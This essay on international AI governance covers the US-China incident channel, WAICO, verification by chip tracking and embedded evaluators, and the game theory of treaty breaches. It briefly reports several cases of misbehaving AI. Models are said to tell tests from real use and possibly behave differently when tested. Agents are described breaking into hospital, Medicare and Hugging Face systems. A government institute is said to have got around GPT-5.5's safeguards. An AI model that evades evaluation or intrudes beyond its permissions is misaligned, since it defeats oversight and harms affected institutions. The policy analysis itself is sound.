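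China's version is more general and does not mention weapons. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents this phrase alongside Bessent's. It describes a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement between the two men.

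Bessent's own wording also leaves unclear whether a drone may choose and attack a lorry by itself, which would be forbidden if humans must be involved in any military decision but allowed if the limit applies only to major actions. A human could also be "involved" by approving a hundred targets in ten minutes without examining any of them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments included it in their written accounts.

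Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He also repeated that whoever wins the race in AI wins. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding on military decisions would work or be monitored (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs still to settle.

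### What the incident channel needs from companies

The agreements give companies no role, although the channel between the two governments could hardly work without them. Suppose a Chinese developer's agent breaks into a hospital network in Ohio during a test. The developer has to notice the intrusion in its logs and tell its own government, which has to decide that the incident is serious enough to report. An American official then has to believe the message and warn the hospital.

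In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says the US and Chinese governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. An obvious trigger would be an agent that gains unauthorised access to a system in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, Washington would not have had to report an incident like the Medicare hack in Australia, which exposed aggregate figures and hurt nobody.

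A government that sends a warning admits that its developer lost control of an agent, and it may reveal what the agent can do. Triolo therefore expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. But if a government stays silent, the other side may mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate.

Earlier hotlines have a mixed record. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, and during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 the Americans used it to explain why their ships were moving in the Mediterranean. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined.

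A warning channel of this kind between two rival countries is closest to a moral community, because a government that conceals an incident risks only criticism and loss of trust. It is hardly a legal community, since no court or regulator can apply its terms, or a political one, since each government decides for itself what to report. The two countries trade with each other, but neither has made that trade depend on the warnings.

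Even so, the two governments have promised these warnings only to each other. If an American AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers in Nairobi, that promise doesn't require either government to tell Kenya. The statement on military decisions could protect people in other countries, who would be among the victims of an automated war, but they can't check whether either army is following it.

The arrangement is still useful. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks that September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, and that talks could still build confidence. If each member believes it can win, a group of two can agree on as little as a group of 128.

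### China's community of states

China's government has its own account of world community, which Xi Jinping has promoted since 2013 as "a community with a shared future for humankind". China added the phrase to the preamble of its constitution in 2018. The government argues that trade, technology and common dangers have tied countries together so closely that none can be secure or prosperous alone. It concludes that countries should treat each other as sovereign equals, settle common problems through consultation, and leave each other free to choose their own political systems.

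This resembles Beck's community of people who face the same danger, and has the same weakness once a state can protect itself. Chinese officials put more emphasis on development. They say poorer countries risk being excluded from AI, and promise to help them catch up. In June 2026 the government published a white paper on its principles for global governance, and announced at the launch that it was speeding up preparations for a new AI organisation (Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026)).

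China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described it as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, warned that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI, and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

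The agreement gives every member state a seat. The lawyer Magliveras (2026) explains that any state may apply, that the organisation deals only with civilian AI, and that its council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of the members present and voting. The quorum is two thirds of the members, so with 38 members, 26 must attend, and if all 26 vote, 18 governments can decide for all 38. Magliveras worries that the organisation could begin with three members and take decisions on a single vote. It would actually need two votes, because two thirds of a two-member quorum means both, but he is right that so small a body would hardly be a world organisation.

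The World AI Cooperation Organization may soon grow. By August, 38 states had signed its founding agreement, and China was the first to ratify it, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia's government accepted the agreement in November (Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so this may be a mix-up between the two.

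Members can expect practical help. China has promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and a weather warning system for 30 states. The organisation is also supposed to match countries that need AI services with countries that supply them, and to coordinate technical standards. But the functions Magliveras lists do not include licensing a model or stopping its release.

Companies have no seat but may donate with the council's approval. The Russian analyst Sytnik, in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, points out that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share and requires no public register of donations. It also has no permanent body of independent scientists. A Chinese developer could therefore pay for a programme that recommends its own models, and a member that objected could ask for consultations but not insist on arbitration.

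Critics object most to the treatment of individual rights. Michael Caster, of the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19, argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that China's idea of sovereignty lets governments control information without regard to human rights law. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's publication, notes that none of the official statements on the World AI Cooperation Organization discussed human rights.

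Cosmopolitans hold that states matter only through the people in them. The agreement refers to a "people-centered approach", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), but the organization's members are governments. If a member government uses a model to find and arrest its critics, those critics have nowhere to complain, and other members who took up their case could be accused of interfering. Because each state has one equal vote, people's shares of a vote are also very unequal. Brunei, which signed in July, has about 460,000 people and China has 1.4 billion, so a Bruneian's share is about 3,000 times as large as a Chinese citizen's.

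The United Nations General Assembly has the same imbalance, and many cosmopolitans accept it. Sovereign equality protects weak countries from strong ones, and so indirectly protects their people. But it lacks a limit on what a government may do to its own population. A member could accept such a limit and keep its vote, as members of the Council of Europe do when they submit to its human rights court.

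Kenyans nevertheless have good reasons to want their government in the organisation. In the same CEIAS collection, Veronika Blablová suggests that China may seem the more predictable partner after Washington's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models. She also suspects that the organisation mostly repackages help that China already gives country by country, and that Chinese standards will spread more through Chinese models than through documents. A hospital that needs a cheap model could still benefit, as long as it can change supplier later.

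Governments may not remain free to deal with both sides. Kazakhstan joined the American-led supply group Pax Silica in June and then became a founder of WAICO. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that states joining both could lose their place in Pax Silica. No G7 or EU member has signed the Chinese agreement, and neither has India. An organisation open to every state can end up limited to one bloc if the other bloc punishes its own members for joining.

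### How many countries take part

The UN reported in 2024 that 118 of its 193 member states, or 61 per cent, were party to none of seven leading AI initiatives. The seven included the OECD's principles and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

Only G7 members had joined all seven initiatives, but one was a statement by G7 ministers, which no other government could have signed. The figure of 118 states is more informative, and most of them are in the Global South.

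More countries take part now, though often in arrangements that ask little of them.

| Arrangement | States taking part | What they have agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | 2 | Talk and warn each other, on undefined terms |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 | Protect their own AI supply chains |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Cooperate on civilian AI |
| Geneva text on autonomous weapons | 128 | Use a non-binding framework |
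| UN Global Dialogue | 163 delegations | Discuss AI and share good practice |

None of these arrangements gives Kenya a say in whether an American or Chinese developer releases a model. Sytnik describes a paradox in which most states help discuss the rules while a few control the models, computing power and standards. A designer who wants to measure inclusion should therefore count the decisions a country can influence rather than its attendance, which is easier to count and easier for powerful states to grant.

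### Whether world community serves the powerful

Critics of cosmopolitanism have long suspected that people who speak for humanity intend to rule it. In 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for trade and territory in Africa. They promised to care for the "moral and material well-being" of the inhabitants, but no African government had a seat. Through the conference, King Leopold II of Belgium gained the Congo as a personal possession. His agents forced its people to collect rubber, taking hostages, burning villages and killing those who refused.

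Rules for AI can also benefit those who write them, for example by setting standards that newcomers cannot afford to meet. In the CEIAS collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, explains that Chinese developers let anyone download their models partly to erode the prices and market share of American rivals. The US government may be sincere when it talks about security, as may China's when it talks about sharing, but each position also benefits that country's own industry.

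The usual reply is that the charge of imperialism is itself cosmopolitan. Anyone who condemns Leopold for what he did in the Congo assumes that a Congolese villager's life matters as much as a Belgian's. Kant assumed the same when he condemned the European trading companies. On this view, the critics have shown that some people abused the ideal or designed bad institutions in its name, but they haven't given a reason to abandon it.

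The reply works well against critics who speak for the people harmed, but less well against those who object that one state or nation has dominated another. These critics may believe in the equality of nations and still deny that foreigners have a right to ask how a government treats its own citizens, which is close to the Chinese government's position. A cosmopolitan can share their objection to domination but will hold that foreigners do have that right.

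The reply also doesn't improve a bad institution. The people of the Congo needed a seat and a veto in Berlin much more than a better theory of why Leopold was wrong. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows how a club can grow without giving its founders unchecked power over newcomers. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it on the first day, and its members agreed to stop buying the harmful chemicals from non-members. China and India at first refused to join because the substitutes were expensive and Western companies owned the patents.

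In 1990 the members created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Rich and poor countries have seven seats each on its committee, and a decision put to a vote needs a majority of each group and two thirds overall. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

An AI club could admit any state whose developers accept the same tests, including China, and use a similar fund to pay for testers and emergency staff in countries like Kenya. Those countries would need half the seats on the committee that spends the money. The ozone treaty had an easier task, however, because chemical companies could profit from selling substitutes, whereas a developer that withholds a dangerous model may have nothing else as valuable to sell. The treaty's founding states also did not think that making the most refrigerants would allow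 one of them to dominate the others.

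## Checking compliance and making a breach costly

A developer that holds back a dangerous model loses customers while a rival secretly keeps working on one. Before agreeing to hold back, it will want to know how anyone would catch the rival and what the rival would lose if caught. Both answers depend on the form of community.

| Form | Typical obligation | Who checks | What a breach costs | How a member leaves |
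|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Warn people whom a model endangers | Journalists, campaigners, employees | Criticism and loss of trust | It announces a new policy |
| Legal | Report a break-in within 72 hours | A regulator, court or arbitrator | A fine, damages or a recall | A state gives notice; a company leaves the market |
| Political | Obey a rule it voted against | The institution's staff and other members | Loss of its vote or seat | It gives notice, often a year or more ahead |
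| Economic | Keep chips from barred buyers | Suppliers, customers, investors | Lost supplies, sales or funding | It finds other partners |

A developer can leave a moral community just by making a public announcement. Anthropic ended its promise to pause training by publishing a new version of its policy, and critics could only complain. Those critics also depend on the company for most of their information about it.

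A legal community can impose heavier penalties, but someone has to gather the evidence and bring the case. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face just one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A state has investigators who can assemble such a case, but a hospital that notices only that its records are gone may never learn whose AI agent took them.

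The members of a political community judge each other, and they hesitate to punish a major funder. The International Labour Organization lost a quarter of its income when the United States left in 1977. The United States returned in 1980.

Economic penalties work quickly, but they hurt whoever imposes them, since a supplier that cuts off a developer loses the sale. A supplier also has little reason to check whether developers meet duties that don't affect the supplier's own business, such as a duty to warn hospitals abroad.

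### Reading reports and testing models

The simplest way to check on a company is to read what it publishes about itself. Readers can see whether a promised report appeared on time and covers the promised subjects, but not whether it is true. An outside reviewer can ask more questions. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research. Anthropic was still revising the report, so METR published its original review, an updated one that anticipated the changes, and an account of how the two differed. This let readers see how Anthropic's case changed during the review.

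Outside testers give a model questions or staged situations and analyse its responses. Six American companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" in an accord announced at the White House in September, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings.

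The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models have become better at telling a test from real use. A model could therefore behave differently when tested, and a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

Testers also need access to the version the public will use. Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around all the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version, so it could not confirm the fix.

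Competing developers sometimes accept the same examination. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write as they work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Every outside report should include a statement like this, because readers cannot otherwise tell whether a redaction removed something important.

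### Evaluators inside the company

The evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September would work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who have access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. Like a tester, they might find that a finished model is dangerous, but they could also find that the company had ignored a warning about it months before.

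OpenAI and Anthropic publicly promised evaluators editorial freedom, but two people told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that the companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take them to a rival. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports, and Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its discussions.

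On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

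Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. In the lowest of its three planned tiers, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

Financial ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluations and that the two have had a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company from inside while doing other significant business with it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen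 earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. It approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron collapsed the next year.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce has six weeks to judge OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

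The arrangements fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

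Another rule limits what assessors can publish from conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and Apollo has no independent proof, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's account.

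In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the programme but points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what other members of a community would most want to know.

Evaluators need time as well as access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. A promise to slow down also means little unless somebody can measure how fast development is going. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR, in a separate project at Anthropic, used about 11 weeks of internal data to estimate that the company was improving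 its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. Redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed figures.

Either company can still end its programme, and the Chinese government has little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American developer. Rival states need evidence they can gather or test themselves.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

Chips are easier to track than ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives inspectors three tasks: keep monitored data centres within the rules, make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and find the chips that are already elsewhere.

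New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three companies supply the fast memory the chips need. Belfield compares this with nuclear technology, where every sensitive product on the international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Finding existing chips is harder. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings that house only 15 per cent. It was looking for large sites and used public sources, so governments could find more. Still, at least hundreds of thousands of chips have no known owner.

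Satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a site just small enough to escape detection could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about 58 days. It would exceed the limit of 10^24 operations in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement in less than three days.

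A trusted server can also help verify where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded question that only that chip can answer. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes no more than 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in Shanghai. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive.

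Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is doing. If the power meters at a data centre show 30 days at full load, but the developer's declared training runs account for only 20, inspectors can ask about the other ten. They can also pick a few short stretches of a declared run at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of six methods. The others are security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, programmes for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could start soonest. Those that rely on equipment still have unsolved technical problems, and a determined state could probably get around them today.

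Using several methods together helps. If three methods each have an even chance of catching a violation, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

However, a government that controls the data centre, the staff and the police may be able to defeat all three at once, so the real figure would be lower.

### Inspecting private chemical plants

Governments have already persuaded private companies to admit international inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers ordinary factories because many chemical weapon ingredients also have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. A government must declare every plant on its territory that handles more than a tonne of it a year, and inspectors may visit plants that handle more than ten tonnes.

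The inspectors give such a plant at least 48 hours' notice and normally stay no more than four days. Factories that handle less dangerous chemicals get five days' notice and a one-day visit. A member can also demand an inspection of any site in another member state at 12 hours' notice, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council votes to stop it. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser who finds nothing looks foolish and risks an inspection in return.

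The rules for these short-notice inspections include detailed protections for trade secrets. The site may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. American manufacturers helped to work out the inspection rules and then lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, partly because it restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it and they stood to lose sales if the United States did not join. The pharmaceutical companies that opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention had no such sales to lose.

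That convention shows what can happen without inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and no outsider had the right to inspect the site.

Chemical weapons inspectors do not catch everything either. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, and member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and an American government would surely want the same power over inspections of data centres.

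An AI agreement could copy the declarations, covering data centres above a certain size instead of factories. It could also copy the limit on samples by having inspectors run an agreed test on the developer's own computers and leave with the result but no copy of the model.

Two days' notice would be far too long for data centres, however, because a developer can stop a training run and delete the files in minutes, whereas chemicals leave traces in pipes. Inspections of data centres would therefore need meters and logs that run all the time and the operator cannot alter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but the most demanding kind, with continuous monitoring designed to detect deception, is not yet feasible.

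### Which promises can be checked today

Anyone can check whether a developer has published its safety framework. Governments can find out whether a very large data centre exists. With the developer's cooperation, outsiders can test how a model behaves in agreed situations, and an embedded team can see whether the company ran the tests it promised. The team could also check whether the company follows the 72-hour rule if it could read the logs of the company's agents. Without the logs, a breach would be discovered only if the victim noticed the break-in.

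Parties that already cooperate can check each other's compliance with a limit on the size of training runs, but they cannot yet verify compliance by a state determined to cheat. Nobody can reliably show that a model will behave in use as it did in tests, or that no small secret data centre exists. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions is even harder to check, because a careless approval leaves the same record as a careful one.

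A ban on certain kinds of AI research has a similar problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could review training data for forbidden improvements, though these may be hard to define in an agreement. Researchers could still make a discovery in a secret data centre and use it there.

Promising only what others can check may not be enough, because a developer can obey a technical rule without making anyone safer, as Baker and colleagues point out. For example, a limit on computing operations is relatively easy to measure, but a model below the limit might still be able to attack a power grid.

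### How quickly a breach must come to light

Two developers that face the prisoner's dilemma only once will both press on. If they face it again every few months, each has to consider what its rival will do after discovering a breach, and the result depends on how long discovery takes.

Suppose each developer earns 3 in every round in which both keep an agreement. One that secretly breaks it earns 5 a round until the other finds out. The agreement then collapses, and both earn 1 in every round after that. Let d, the discount factor, express how much a developer values the next round compared with this one. If d is 0.8, a payment of 100 in the next round is worth 80 now. Keeping the agreement forever is worth

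3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d).

If detection takes k rounds, a breach is worth

[5(1 − d^k) + d^k] / (1 − d).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, which means

d^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

So d must be at least 0.50 if detection takes one round, 0.71 if it takes two and 0.84 if it takes four. For a developer with a d of 0.8, keeping the agreement is worth 15, while a breach is worth 12.2 if detection takes two rounds and 16.8 if it takes four. This developer would therefore keep the agreement if inspections detect a breach in two rounds, but break it if they take four.

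Both impatience and the belief that the race may end soon lower d. If a chief executive sees a one-in-five chance in each round that the race will end, her d cannot exceed 0.8, however patient she is. Agreements are therefore harder to keep when the parties believe the decisive moment is near.

A bigger reward for breaching has the same effect. If a secret breach yields 20 a round instead of 5, d must be at least 17/19, or about 0.89, even when detection takes only one round. If detection takes four rounds, d must be at least 0.97.

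In practice the punishment may be weaker than in the model. A developer that ends the agreement also hurts itself, earning 1 instead of 3, so it will be tempted to forgive a breach. Inspectors can also make mistakes, and an agreement that collapses at the first false alarm will not last long. Smaller penalties that keep the agreement in place are therefore useful.

The threat of later punishment cannot deter a breach that brings lasting dominance. Suppose the cheat becomes so powerful that nobody can punish it, and it earns 5 in every round forever. The breach is then worth 5 / (1 − d), which is more than the 3 / (1 − d) from complying, whatever d is. The other members have to act before such a breach succeeds.

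### What a penalty can achieve

Loss of reputation is the easiest penalty to impose because it requires no court or vote. It affects a developer that needs the trust of hospitals and banks or wants to recruit researchers who care about safety. The penalty matters less when all the developer's competitors have similar incidents, because customers then have no better alternative.

A fine can deter even an impatient developer from breaching the agreement. In the game above, a developer with a d of 0.4 values keeping the agreement at 5 and breaching it at 5.67, even if the breach is detected after one round. A fine of 1.67 in the next round removes that advantage. If inspectors catch only one breach in four, the fine has to be about four times as large. Even the largest fine under the AI Act would hardly deter a breach that won a developer the whole market, and no regulator can fine the United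 States or China.

Exclusion from chips or markets can hurt a developer much more than a fine. It is most useful if the developer can end it by complying, which current American chip controls do not allow. Baker and colleagues suggest that exporters could relax bans on whole countries if they could verify what buyers do with the chips. A Chinese hospital could then keep its supply by proving that it doesn't train frontier models, and would risk losing that supply if it lied.

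Sabotage is the only penalty intended to take effect before a rival becomes dominant. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang expect that a state which sees a rival close to a decisive lead in AI will try to disable the rival's project. It might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. Because each great power can do this to the others, none can count on becoming dominant through a sudden push. The three writers call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

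Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that the threat of mutual sabotage probably would not work as a deterrent, and Jason Ross Arnold stressed how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. A training run that will produce a decisive lead is harder to recognise than a missile launch, because it looks much like one that will produce a small improvement. A state could attack too late, or bomb a harmless data centre and start a war. Sabotage may also only delay the victim, which could then rebuild underground.

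Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence is still the best option. Uncertainty may even help their case, since a state that doesn't know what would provoke an attack has reason to avoid anything that might. But the people who would suffer have no say in these decisions. A hospital in a third country would lose its records if it kept them in the data centre that was attacked.

The threat of sabotage is therefore a poor basis for a community, though it could push states towards one. A government that fears an attack on its data centres has a strong reason to let inspectors in, because they can confirm that it isn't racing ahead in AI development.

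### Whether states keep agreements that stop suiting them

Realists in international relations hold that states with no authority above them pursue their own security and power. In the 1990s the realist John Mearsheimer argued that international institutions mostly reflect the interests of powerful states and have little influence of their own. On this view, no inspection or penalty will hold a great power to an AI agreement it wants to leave.

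High compliance rates do not refute the realists. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in 1996 that states may comply with most treaties only because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. A fair test of the realist view needs an agreement that became burdensome for some of its members.

The Montreal Protocol began much as a realist would predict. The American government expected it to prevent a great many skin cancers at modest cost, and DuPont, the largest producer of the ozone-depleting gases, came to support international limits in 1986. But the treaty's trade ban and fund then changed what was in other countries' interests.

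The Montreal Protocol survived breaches. Russia admitted that it could not stop producing ozone-depleting CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its CFC exports, foreign donors paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000.

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, where factories were illegally using the gas to make foam. The Chinese government stayed in the treaty and cracked down on the factories, and emissions soon fell. Detection took about six years, which would be far too slow for AI, but the treaty had the great advantage that anyone with the right instruments can measure the air.

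The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 fits the realist view better. Canada promised to cut its average greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they rose far above that target. For each excess tonne, a country had to give up 1.3 tonnes of allowances in the next period. In December 2011 Canada announced that it would leave, and its environment minister said that staying would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, 16 days before the first period ended, so Canada avoided the penalty.

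Realists are right that a state will seriously consider leaving an agreement once it becomes burdensome. But the state's interests depend partly on the agreement itself. The Montreal Protocol's members had given Russia and China reasons to stay, while Kyoto's penalty applied in a later commitment period that Canada could decline to join.

An AI agreement would have to penalise members for a breach before they can leave. They could deposit money in advance, or receive chips in instalments that stop as soon as inspectors find a violation. A year's notice of withdrawal, like Canada's, is long enough to train a new model, so inspectors should keep their access until the notice runs out.

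## Judging agreements in which the forms run together

Russia and China stayed in the Montreal Protocol because it backed its legal duties with a trade ban and a fund. An arrangement that works through more than one of the four forms is a hybrid. Intelsat, for example, combined an agreement between governments with a business. Hybrids can be stronger than any single form, but they are also easier to misjudge, because a court may be able to enforce a sentence on a company's website but not a document signed by a president.

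### What the White House accord asks of companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

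The one-page text describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keeps them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and has faults fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives all of their reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

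The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the signatories are committed to them either way.

Who is a member? The heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No foreign developer signed either. Trump signed, but none of the four layers requires anything of the government, so the state acted more as a witness than as a member.

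It is harder to say what members owe, and to whom. None of the accord's duties are owed to outsiders, despite its cosmopolitan language about a positive future for "the American people and the world". The auditor's report goes to the board, and no layer requires the company to publish it or to warn anyone outside. The accord would have required OpenAI to fix the controls that let its agent into the Australian Medicare portal, but OpenAI could still have waited until September to tell Australia.

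The companies decide nearly everything themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no single testing method. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The panel of engineers who judged their own colleague had the same weakness, but it could at least expel her.

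Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no formal enforcement mechanism in the accord and reports that some commentators doubt whether the controls are strict or clear enough. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". "Morally binding" is fair if it means that a company that breaks its word will face criticism. The comparison to a constitution is not fair, because a constitution limits whoever governs and sets up bodies to apply those limits. Zuckerberg more modestly called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

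The promises became more definite on 3 December, when officials met all six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by then. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and somebody still has to develop standards for the audits, so the auditors may start work before those standards are agreed. The dates are still useful because outsiders can see when a company misses one.

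### When a broken promise counts as deception

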